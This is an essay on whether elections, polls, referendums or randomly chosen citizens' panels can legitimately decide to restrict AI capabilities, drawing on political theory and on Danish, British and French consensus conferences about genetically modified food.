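An election decides who becomes president, but the law determines what the president may do. Voters in 2024 chose who would exercise the powers Congress had granted, and did not vote on whether to add new ones. On Christiano's account, the authority comes from an assembly in which everyone has an equal say. An official who goes beyond the assembly's laws replaces its judgement with their own, however many votes they won. The order therefore had some democratic authority if it stayed within those laws, but if it went beyond them, Trump's victory doesn't supply the authority it lacked.

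Popper's argument doesn't justify the order either. Trump cannot run for a third term, although voters can punish his party. To do that sensibly, they need to know what his administration has decided, and much of it is secret. In August the government finished a framework for reviewing new models but didn't publish it. In October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to see it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

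Secret approval seems to have become routine. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to release it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that an administration could use such a system to favour a company in which the president's family had invested. The centre is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but R Street, which favours free markets, also disliked the June order.

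The best defence of the order is that it allowed the president to act quickly, and the centre itself accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Under such a law, the June controls might have been legitimate for a few days even if they later proved mistaken. Christiano thinks judicial review is justified only where courts reliably strike down the right laws, and he isn't sure American courts do. But here a court would check whether an official had followed the legislature's instructions, which is a much easier power to defend.

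### What the polls asked

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. Across these polls, 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly", too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly, 33% about right |
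| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right |
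| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were taken within two weeks of each other and asked nearly the same thing, but their totals differ by 22 points. Different samples and methods may explain part of this. Quinnipiac also mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to stop and a natural point at which to start again. In its poll, 30% wanted to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. A government seeking a mandate could cite whichever result it preferred.

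The unease crosses party lines. Most Republicans said AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls that reported results by party, and in the fourth, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. But no poll asked about a particular capability, whether it should exist, or who should decide. Someone who thinks workplaces are adopting AI too quickly might still be happy for security firms to have the best hacking tools available.

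A poll also doesn't give anyone authority, whereas voters in an election know that their votes will put somebody in power. In a poll, the pollster picks the question, the respondents don't have to live with the result, and no official has promised to act on it.

Elections decide who governs, but they don't show what voters want on any one issue. Suppose party A would slow AI down and party B would not, and they also disagree about taxes and immigration. Each voter supports the party they agree with on at least two of the three issues, which may not be the party they agree with on AI.

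| Share of voters | Agree on AI with | On taxes | On immigration | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | A | A | A |
| 20% | A | B | B | B |
| 20% | B | A | B | B |
| 20% | B | B | A | B |

In a two-party election, a party can lose with 40% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer its policy on every issue, including AI, a result political scientists call Ostrogorski's paradox. Voters also care about some issues more than others, which makes an election result even harder to interpret. In September, Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown, and Democrats attacked him for it in the midterm campaign, but even a landslide would not have shown what voters thought about AI.

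### A worry that parliament did not discuss

Representatives can also fail to consider what bothers people most. In the 1990s, European policy on genetically modified food dealt mainly with risks and economic prospects, but many people had other objections, including that the food was unnatural. In response, policymakers promised to consider "ethical aspects" too. *Listened to, but not heard!* (Lassen, 2018) examined Danish parliamentary debates from 2002 and 2015 and found that members of parliament had not considered the fundamental objections, in particular the one about unnaturalness.

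A parliament is entitled to reject a popular argument. Many scientists think that "unnatural" is a poor guide to whether food is safe, and a member could have said so. Lassen complains that the debate never got as far as discussing this, and he suggests that the omission may undermine politicians' legitimacy and leave people disillusioned with parliament. His study covers two debates in one small country, so it can't show how often this happens.

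The same thing could easily happen with AI. Lawmakers can discuss the chance of a cyberattack because experts will give them an estimate. Someone who thinks a machine should never imitate a dead parent, however safely, has no estimate to offer, so a debate about risk will have no obvious place for that view.

### Lobbying, short terms and referendums

Companies have a strong incentive to influence these debates. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose permitting a capability would earn one company $10 billion and cost each of 330 million Americans $40 in expected damage. The public would lose $13.2 billion, more than the company gained, but the company would still hire lobbyists and few people would write to Congress over $40.

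AI companies and their investors already spend large sums on American politics. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, partly to oppose state rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. It is better to have companies on both sides than all on one, but this still leaves out people whom no company finds it useful to represent. Lobbying can also help the public, as it did when the Red Cross and blinded veterans campaigned against laser weapons.

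Short terms of office make prevention unattractive to politicians. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of damage. A politician who forbids a dangerous capability has the same problem, because the companies that lose money will complain immediately, while nobody will see the disaster that the ban prevented.

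A referendum avoids some of these difficulties by letting people vote on one question. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, which has never operated. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it several times since. The moratorium did not cover research, so it too banned a use.

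Even in a referendum on a single question, other issues can influence how people vote. Before Austria's referendum on a nuclear power station, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against the station whatever they thought of nuclear energy. He lost, but stayed in office and won the next election. Referendum campaigns also attract lobbyists, and voters do not have to study the subject, although Ireland has sometimes asked a citizens' assembly to examine a question first.

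Timing would be the biggest obstacle to voting on AI capabilities. The Austrians voted on a finished building, and the Swiss on crops that farmers elsewhere had grown for years. A vote on whether to develop Mythos Preview's hacking skill would have had to take place before anyone had seen the skill.

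## Why would citizens chosen by lot have a claim to decide?

Few voters will spend a week learning how AI systems exploit software flaws, even if they have to vote on the subject in a referendum. A hundred people chosen by lot might, if somebody paid them for their time and brought in good witnesses to inform them. Supporters of citizens' panels think this preparation gives the panel a claim to decide, although nobody elected its members and most would know little about AI at the start.

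### Reasons that other people could accept

Much of the theory comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a free discussion, persuaded by better arguments rather than by money or threats. No legislature has ever met that standard, but it takes into account how a decision was argued, which a vote count leaves out. If a majority banned AI voice copying, Christiano would ask whether the patients who rely on it had an equal vote, and Habermas would also ask whether anyone had answered their arguments.

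In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues that because citizens force laws on one another, they owe one another reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. A law needs to be good, and the people who must obey it also need to be able to see why it is.

Habermas was thinking of parliaments and public debate at large. Robert Dahl, a critic of rule by experts, suggested in 1970 that a random sample of citizens could do some of the deliberating. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) quotes his fuller version from 1989, in which a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people would study one issue, possibly for a year, and then announce its choices. It could hold hearings, commission research and meet by telecommunications, with scholars to advise it. There could be one for each major issue and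 another to set the agenda. Dahl wanted these bodies to work alongside legislatures, not replace them.

James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, argues that competitive democracy leaves "the problem of collective will formation" unsolved even where speech is free and votes are fair, because people can vote without ever having formed a considered view (Fishkin, 2020). A deliberative poll estimates what the whole public would think if it had a good chance to consider the matter. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that this is the judgement of a hypothetical public, and the actual public may still think something else.

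In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further than Dahl and argues that randomly chosen citizens should make laws. Elections favour people who are confident, well connected or well known, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern. She has since proposed panels for AI.

Any one citizen's chance of being drawn is very small. If the United States drew 150 people from about 260 million adults, each adult would have a 1 in 1.7 million chance of serving. Even with a hundred such panels a year for sixty years, the chance of ever serving would be roughly 1 in 300. An equal chance is still a fair way to hand out scarce seats, and people who weren't drawn can't complain that somebody else was favoured. But as with Estlund's coin toss, that fairness doesn't explain why they should obey the people who were drawn.

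Supporters therefore usually make two further claims: that panels decide well, because their members learn and discuss, and that they represent everyone fairly, because their members resemble the population. Lafont calls these the "filter" and the "mirror". The two can conflict. Organisers might get better decisions by adding foreign security engineers and excluding anyone likely to be biased, but the panel would then resemble the population less. If resemblance were enough, organisers could run an ordinary poll and skip the weekends of study.

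### Can many amateurs be right?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that people often cite in favour of large groups. Suppose there is a correct answer to whether a capability would do more harm than good, and 101 people vote on it. If each is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 84% of the time. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 55%, so a wrong majority becomes less likely.

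The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding members lowers that chance further. Whether a panel decides well therefore depends on whether its members would be right more than half the time, and there is no general reason to expect that of untrained people on a question about software exploits.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer amateurs to specialists. Eleven independent specialists who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time, and it would take about 200 independent amateurs who are each right 55% of the time to match them. If all voters were as competent as the panel's members, the theorem would favour a referendum because it has more voters. A panel has an advantage only if studying the question makes its members better judges of it than the electorate.

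But studying together breaks the assumption of independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a secret ballot is not enough to restore it. Secrecy stops one member's vote from influencing another's, but members who have read the same misleading report will still tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose everyone on a panel reads the same briefing. It is sound 80% of the time, and each member then has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each member's chance of being right is only 30%. Overall, each member is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). The table compares this panel with one whose members are also right 62% of the time but make their mistakes independently.

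| Members | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

The panel with the shared briefing can't do better than the briefing, however large the panel gets, so whoever writes the briefing has a lot of power. For an unreleased AI model, much of the evidence would have to come from the company that built it.

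Discussion makes members' votes even less independent, but it may also make each member a better judge. The encyclopedia entry concludes that it usually does, though groups sometimes follow a bad leader or spread one member's mistake. If discussion raised each member's chance of being right from 45% to 55%, a panel that was usually wrong would become usually right, provided the members' remaining mistakes were not too closely linked.

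*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how members influence one another. It analysed two online deliberative polls that covered 32 countries, ranking participants by how strongly they agreed with each proposal before and after the discussions, and did the same for people who only answered the surveys. The order changed more among participants on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in the other, so they were not all simply drifting the same way.

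In a third poll, with 617 participants at American colleges and universities, the more support people voiced for a proposal in their small group, the more the group moved towards it. Even members who had not spoken on the proposal moved, though slightly less. The link was stronger where speakers supported their views with examples and anecdotes, but new information made no comparable difference. The study was observational, so it can't show that the statements caused the shifts. If they did, that would lend some support to Habermas's view that justifications matter, but it would also be a problem for Condorcet's argument, because one persuasive anecdote can mislead a whole group.

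The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. There is a correct answer to whether a hacking tool will let criminals shut down a power grid, but there may not be one to whether $10 billion a year of better security is worth a 1% chance of that happening. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theorem can cover moral questions if there are moral facts of any kind, even ones that a society has constructed for itself. People who doubt that moral facts exist can apply the theorem only to the factual questions behind a prohibition, where specialists have the strongest claim.

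### Does diversity beat ability?

Landemore has relied on a different argument, which starts from how people search for solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated simple computer programs searching a circle of 2,000 positions for the one with the highest value. Each program had three step sizes between 1 and 20, and moved whenever a step took it to a higher value. A group of ten programs picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better than a group of the ten that scored highest individually.

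Hong and Page's explanation was that the best programs were similar, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random group was more likely to include a program that could get further. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* adds that this depends on the problem. Random groups have more varied approaches than groups of experts when there are many false peaks and many possible ways to search.

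Hong and Page also published a theorem, which Page later said was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. Landemore concluded from it that, under the right conditions, a random group of people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins". She used this to argue for replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem proves very little. It assumes that no single program can always find the best answer, that all the programs together always can, and that a second copy of a program adds nothing. Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six programs. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that contains all six. The best fifty of 10,000 rolls will all be copies of the best program, which are no more use than one copy. The first, "diverse" group wins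 because it contains the best program and the other five as well.

The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and when Thompson reran it, the random group won again. But groups that Thompson chose to be as different as possible, on Hong and Page's measure, did worse than a typical random group, so diversity alone doesn't explain the random groups' success.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the theorem assumes all the problem solvers agree on which answers are better, so they never end in disagreement. This assumption matters even more for a prohibition. Members of a panel on AI that can design viruses would disagree about which answers are better, because some would care more about the vaccines and others about the risk of a pandemic. Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion from somewhat different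 assumptions, but doesn't claim that we can learn anything about society from it either.

Diversity may still help. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than ability when a group is estimating a quantity, but less on difficult technical problems. That would leave the search for exploits to specialists. But security engineers might not know how long a hospital can function without its records, and a nurse probably would. Even without a theorem, that is a good reason to include nurses, though not much of a reason to leave out the engineers.

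### How well can 150 people stand in for a country?

Even a perfectly random panel will differ from the public by chance. If a share p of the public holds a view, then 95% of the time the share in a random sample of n people will be within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. When opinion is evenly divided, this margin is about 15 percentage points either way for a panel of 40 people and 8 for a panel of 150.

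Spada and Peixoto found that the median panel in a large OECD database had 40 members, and that three quarters had fewer than 78. Only six had more than 800. The next table shows the chance that a panel voting before any discussion would lack a majority for a prohibition that most of the public supported.

| Panel size | Margin of error | No majority if 60% of the public is in favour | No majority if 55% is in favour |
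|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 points | 28% | 44% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% | 32% |
| 150 | 8 points | 1% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

A consensus conference of 16 people is therefore nearly useless for measuring opinion in a divided public, although it may still produce good arguments. The thousand people Dahl proposed seems a sensible number.

These figures don't account for bias in who accepts the invitation. If people who are frightened of AI are more willing to spend a weekend discussing it, a larger panel will reproduce that bias more precisely. Balancing the panel by age, sex and education helps only as far as those traits predict what people think. A 50-year-old teacher who volunteers may have different views on AI from one who ignores the invitation.

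Some organisers require a supermajority to make up for small samples. With 40 members and a two-thirds rule, a panel would rarely support a prohibition that most of the public opposed. But if 60% of the public wanted the prohibition, only about one panel in five would start out with the votes to pass it. The rule favours whatever happens when the panel fails to agree, so the result depends heavily on whether the panel is voting to forbid a capability or to permit one.

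Once members start talking, the margin of error no longer applies. Spada and Peixoto distinguish how closely a panel resembles the public at the start from how closely its conclusion matches what the public would decide after a similar process. A single panel gives very little evidence of the second, because its members influence one another and a different group might have reached a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto recommend running several panels separately to see whether they agree, but warn that this would be expensive and technically difficult.

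They would prefer supporters to stop claiming that panels represent the whole population. A panel can instead be justified because it includes people whom existing institutions ignore, or because it prevents an organised minority from dominating everyone else. The second justification suits AI fairly well. Companies can fund a politician's campaign for years, but they can't court 150 panel members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be until the draw. Companies would still have a strong incentive to try to influence the panel's briefing.

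Better sampling also does nothing for people in other countries, since even a perfect sample of Americans represents only Americans.

### Deferring to strangers

Suppose a panel of 150 citizens chosen by lot votes 90 to 60 to prohibit AI that can exploit software flaws, and the law makes its decision binding. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose. She calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make after thinking it through with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about exploits can follow the advice of a group that shares their values without doing so.

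On this view, the panel's resemblance to the public can't justify trusting it, because members of the public disagree with one another. People who trust Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative panel would include supporters of both. The 60 members who voted against the prohibition heard the same evidence as the 90 who voted for it, so a citizen who wasn't on the panel can't assume they would have joined the majority.

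Studying the question also makes the members less like the public, and the more their opinions change, the weaker their claim to speak for it. Lafont warns that panels could become "the ultimate usurpers", because they start out so similar to the public that people may not notice the difference.

Lafont goes too far in claiming that outsiders have no more reason to expect to agree with the majority than with the minority. If the panel is a good sample, a randomly chosen outsider would have had about a 60% chance of siding with the 90 in the majority. Goodin makes the related point that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that deferring for that reason would not be blind. But the reason hardly applies to people who already know that their values are unusual. A researcher who thinks governments should never restrict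 software can predict that most panels will vote the other way.

A panel chosen by lot makes no promises and disbands when it finishes, so nobody can vote it out. People whose candidate loses an election also have to obey rulers they did not choose, but they know what the winner promised and can campaign to remove the winner.

A binding panel could still answer to somebody. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge replied to Lafont that deference to a body isn't blind if citizens authorise it and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answered that a country run by a dictator would not be a democracy just because its citizens could one day change their minds. This is a poor comparison for a panel that decides a single question under a law that parliament can repeal. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one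 so that the public could scrutinise each proposal before it became law, though the chamber chosen by lot would then no longer decide alone.

Lafont does not object to panels that advise, and thinks they could be especially useful to minorities. A group that has failed to persuade the public can point to a panel that adopted its view after hearing the evidence, and ask others to reconsider. Revel and Pénigaud similarly compare collective judgements to a compass that helps people find their way without fixing the route. But politicians can ignore advice, and if voters who never heard the panel's reasons make the final decision, the benefit of the panel's study may be lost.

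Panels could also have the power to trigger a referendum, which would force a decision but leave it to voters. Mark Warren and Michael MacKenzie have suggested that voters who have no view on a question could follow a panel's recommendation. Lafont calls this blind deference too, and she worries that it would exaggerate public support. A measure that would have won 65% of the vote might get 80% because people copied the panel. But voters already copy political parties, though they choose parties whose values they share. A panel could help them do something similar by publishing the reasons on both sides along with its vote. A referendum would still be slow.

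The most ambitious reply is that people could learn to trust panels as they trust juries. Courts send people to prison when twelve strangers find them guilty, and most of the public accepts this without reading the evidence. Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow and colleagues, in which people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they thought its members were like them, even after allowing for whether they liked the decision. Respondents also wanted the assembly to include members from the opposing camp. Lafont fairly responds that people's trust in a panel doesn't establish that it deserves their trust.

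People also trust juries with a narrower job. Juries usually decide what one defendant did, under a law someone else wrote, and the defendant can appeal. Courts remove jurors who seem biased, even if that makes the jury less representative of the population. People can trust a jury to decide whether a man robbed a bank without sharing the jurors' values, but they may need to share those values before they trust it to decide how much pandemic risk is acceptable.

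Juries in American negligence cases decide whether a company took reasonable care, which depends partly on how much risk people should have to put up with. A citizens' panel could similarly decide whether an AI capability posed an "unreasonable risk", if a law used those words and gave the panel the job. Developers would then have to comply because the law gave the panel its authority, just as they would with an expert agency. But a negligence verdict binds only the parties to one case, whereas the panel's ruling would bind every developer in the country, so an unlucky draw of panel members could do much more damage.

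## What did consensus conferences on earlier technologies achieve?

Danish consensus conferences produced advice that was not binding on anyone. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology brought small groups of lay people together with experts and sent the groups' advice to parliament. *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999) counts 18 consensus conferences in Denmark and at least 19 elsewhere by the end of 1999. More than half of those outside Denmark were about genetic technologies, which many people at the time wanted to stop.

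### From newspaper advertisement to parliament

A conference took about a year to prepare. A management committee defined the subject, oversaw the choice of members and picked the speakers for the preparatory weekends. Members usually applied by answering a press advertisement, and the organisers chose about 15 of the applicants. People who answer an advertisement about gene technology are probably more interested in it than their neighbours, so this method differed from a lottery. The Board may have changed its method later. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), an entry in an online database of public participation, describes the 1999 panel as a stratified random sample.

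At the end of the second preparatory weekend, the members wrote their own questions and chose experts from the committee's list to answer them. On the third weekend, they questioned those experts for two days in front of journalists and interested groups. They then had about 24 hours to write a report, which went to parliament and the press.

*The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) explains that the agreement is supposed to come from deliberation, not from a majority vote or bargaining. The Board told panels in its guidelines to seek the widest agreement they could reach, and to include minority opinions only where members disagreed very widely.

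The format came from the United States, where the National Institutes of Health began holding consensus conferences on disputed medical treatments in the late 1970s. Most of the American panellists were specialists. In the Danish version, lay members framed the questions, a role that the Open University's *The consensus conference concept* calls critical. The organisers still had considerable control, since they set the subject, arranged the briefing and drew up the list of experts.

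### No public money for animal gene technology

The first Danish panel met in 1987 to discuss gene technology in industry and agriculture, a subject too broad to reduce to a single yes-or-no question. Parliament was debating the issue at the same time, and then voted to exclude animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987 to 1990. *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) describes this as parliament accepting one of the panel's key recommendations.

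But the year before the panel gave its advice, parliament had already voted for something stricter. Environmental groups, led by NOAH, the Danish branch of Friends of the Earth, had started a public debate in the mid-1980s. In 1986 a "green" majority in parliament passed a law against releasing genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about the ecological consequences, which in practice banned releases for several years.

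The panel probably made some difference, because the 1986 restriction covered the release of organisms into the environment and did not imply any decision about which animal research to fund. But nobody can say how parliament would have voted without the panel. The vote was also much weaker than a prohibition, since it withheld public money for four years but did not stop anyone from doing the research with other funds.

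Levidow thinks the conference mattered more through the public debate around it. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology. Members of parliament began to question regulators closely about herbicides and farming methods, often using questions from environmental groups. Danish officials then pressed the European Union to assess the same issues.

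### Irradiated food, gene therapy and modified food

In 1989 a Danish panel considered which foods, if any, producers should be allowed to treat with radiation to kill insects and bacteria. Parliament decided against irradiating any food except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy. Of all the Danish cases, this comes closest to a panel helping to forbid something. But the ban covered only one use of the technology, and companies could still irradiate other products, such as medical supplies.

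The Board asked its most direct question about permission in September 1995, when, according to Participedia, it had 11 people consider whether Denmark should allow gene therapy. The experts told the panel that nobody could patent a medical treatment. That was Danish practice, but six months earlier the United States had granted a broad patent on one method of gene therapy. A panel worried about companies controlling the treatment would have wanted to know this, and its members could hardly have learned it on their own over three weekends.

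The 1999 panel on genetically modified food had 14 members. The Board asked for their views on regulation and ethics, not for a decision to permit or forbid the food. The panel wanted very strict regulation but not a complete ban. Its members thought modified foods offered few or no direct advantages then, but could not rule out advantages later. They asked for health and environmental checks and full information for consumers. They also wanted rules to prevent monopolies, good access to the plants for developing countries, and more public research so that regulators would know as much as the manufacturers. Participedia found no information on whether any of this became policy.

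### Did members of parliament notice?

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, tried to measure the conferences' influence. He surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their assessment. He also thought it was more likely to be effective in a country with a strong and articulate civil society.

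The second conclusion fits what happened in 1987, when environmental groups and trade unions were arguing about gene technology both before and after the panel met. It also makes the panels' influence harder to isolate, because panels seem to work best where campaigners are already pressing parliament. Surveys of politicians can't fully solve this problem. A member of parliament may remember a report because it supported what they already meant to do, or may say they value the public's advice because it sounds good.

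### Britain and France

Britain's first national consensus conference met in London in November 1994 to discuss plant biotechnology. Its 16 members included a student taking A-levels, a road sweeper and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Staff at the Science Museum proposed the event. The public body that funds biological research paid for it, after some reluctance, because it thought crops were the "least contentious" part of biotechnology.

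Campaigners accused the organisers of belonging to the pro-biotechnology lobby. To prove its independence, the panel kept the steering committee's representatives, including the panel's own facilitator, out of the room while it wrote the report. The members said British regulation was among the most stringent but could be better. They wanted compulsory labelling and, unlike the government, opposed extending patent rights.

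The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". A campaign group printed extracts from the same report under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government. Parliament had no relevant decision to make at the time, so the report had little chance of changing one. Levidow notes that the report helped officials at the environment ministry defend their safety rules against companies and other ministries that wanted looser ones.

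France's conference could influence a government decision, but part of that decision had already been made. In November 1997 the new left-green government announced in a single press release that it would allow farmers to grow a genetically modified maize and hold a public debate on modified crops. Environmental and farmers' groups complained that the debate was meant to make people accept a decision the government had already made. The organisers had six months to prepare, half the usual time, and the conference took place in June 1998, while France was hosting the football World Cup.

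The parliamentary office that ran it kept campaigners and companies off the steering committee. It also hired a marketing agency to recruit the panel, because a committee member feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines" sent by pressure groups. The panel proved hard to manipulate. Its members interrupted the experts and made them return to points they had avoided, and one newspaper called the citizens discourteous. After questioning 27 experts, the members worked overnight and wrote their report in 20 hours.

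The panel accepted the technology on conditions, a position observers summed up as "yes, but". Some members wanted a moratorium until those conditions were met. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament in charge, finished his own report six days later, after eight months of consulting experts. He disagreed with the panel on two points. One was that the panel wanted citizens to sit on the expert committee that assessed new crops, while he wanted them on a separate body.

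In July 1998 the government approved two more kinds of maize and imposed a two-year suspension on crops that can cross with wild plants, such as oilseed rape. It refused the panel's request to rule out crops containing genes for antibiotic resistance, which developers used as markers. Marris and Joly point out that the government had announced essentially the same policy the previous November. They conclude that the conference mainly gave the policy more legitimacy, since not everyone in the government had supported it. In their focus groups, hardly anybody had heard of the conference, and participants took this as a sign that the government had not wanted a real debate.

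### Similar briefs, similar answers

Panels in different countries reached much the same conclusions about genetically modified crops and food. The table also includes a Danish citizens' jury from 2005, based on Participedia's description.

| Panel | Overall view | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994 | Accept, with better regulation | Compulsory labelling, no extension of patents |
| France, 1998 | Accept on conditions; some members wanted a moratorium first | Labelling and tracing, liability for harm, public research, citizens in the regulatory system |
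| Denmark, 1999 | Strict regulation, no complete ban | Checks on health and environment, consumer information, limits on monopolies |
| Denmark, 2005 | Most members in favour of growing new modified plants | Strict control, labelling, protection of groundwater |

This is some evidence that the results were not arbitrary. Panels of about 15 people could easily have reached opposite conclusions by chance, but these did not, even though they met in different countries over 11 years. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared conferences on food biotechnology that Denmark, Canada and Australia all held in March 1999. It concluded that the model "travels well", meaning that it works across countries and cultures. This judgement is about the format, which can work well in three countries even if their panels disagree.

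In *Democracy at its best*, Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe (2007) studied three conferences on genetically modified organisms, in France, Norway and Denmark, and found that views on the legitimate purpose of such a conference differed by country. One government may see a panel as advice to parliament while another sees it as a way to educate the public, so similar reports can have quite different effects.

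The search for consensus may explain why the answers were so alike. Suppose 90% of the public wanted to ban a technology. Only 23% of random 14-person panels would have no opponents of the ban (0.9¹⁴). If 70% wanted the ban, supporters would be in the majority on about 91% of panels, but fewer than 1% of panels would have no opponents. Members can persuade one another, but a panel that needs everyone's agreement will often have to settle for something that both supporters and opponents of a ban can accept, most obviously strict regulation.

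Marris and Joly observe that panels typically set conditions for a technology to go ahead and seldom decide for or against it. If this is partly because panels must reach consensus, their record is weaker evidence than it seems of whether ordinary people are willing to forbid a technology. Several members of the 1999 panel, for example, might have voted for a ban if there had been a vote.

Timing probably pushed the panels in the same direction. In 1987 gene technology was at an early stage, and many choices were still open. By the late 1990s companies had been developing modified crops for well over a decade, and American farmers were growing them on a large scale. As Marris and Joly put it, citizens faced the products "literally, on their plates". They could still ask for labels, but no single country could realistically decide any longer that the technology should not exist.

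### Who turned up to "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government held a much larger exercise called "GM Nation?", a six-week debate, open to anyone, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that about 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings. People also returned about 36,500 feedback forms.

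The organisers separately recruited 77 people not already involved in the issue, who reflected a broad demographic cross-section. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject, and then met again. The organisers meant these groups as a check on the open meetings.

Just over half of those who returned forms never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The recruited groups wanted to delay growing them rather than rule it out, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*. They had more doubts about their own views than the people who returned forms and were more willing to see benefits. Over the two weeks, they became more worried about the risks but also more convinced that the technology could have medical uses.

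The evaluators then commissioned a survey of the general public. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the forms with the answers of a representative sample of 1,363 people and concluded that the forms did not fully represent British opinion. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), 36% of those surveyed opposed genetically modified food, 13% supported it and about 40% did neither.

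In the survey of the public, 85% thought that scientists did not know enough about the long-term health effects of modified crops, as did 93% of the volunteers who returned forms. The two groups differed much more on whether the crops could help developing countries. 56% of the survey sample thought they could, compared with 13% of the volunteers.

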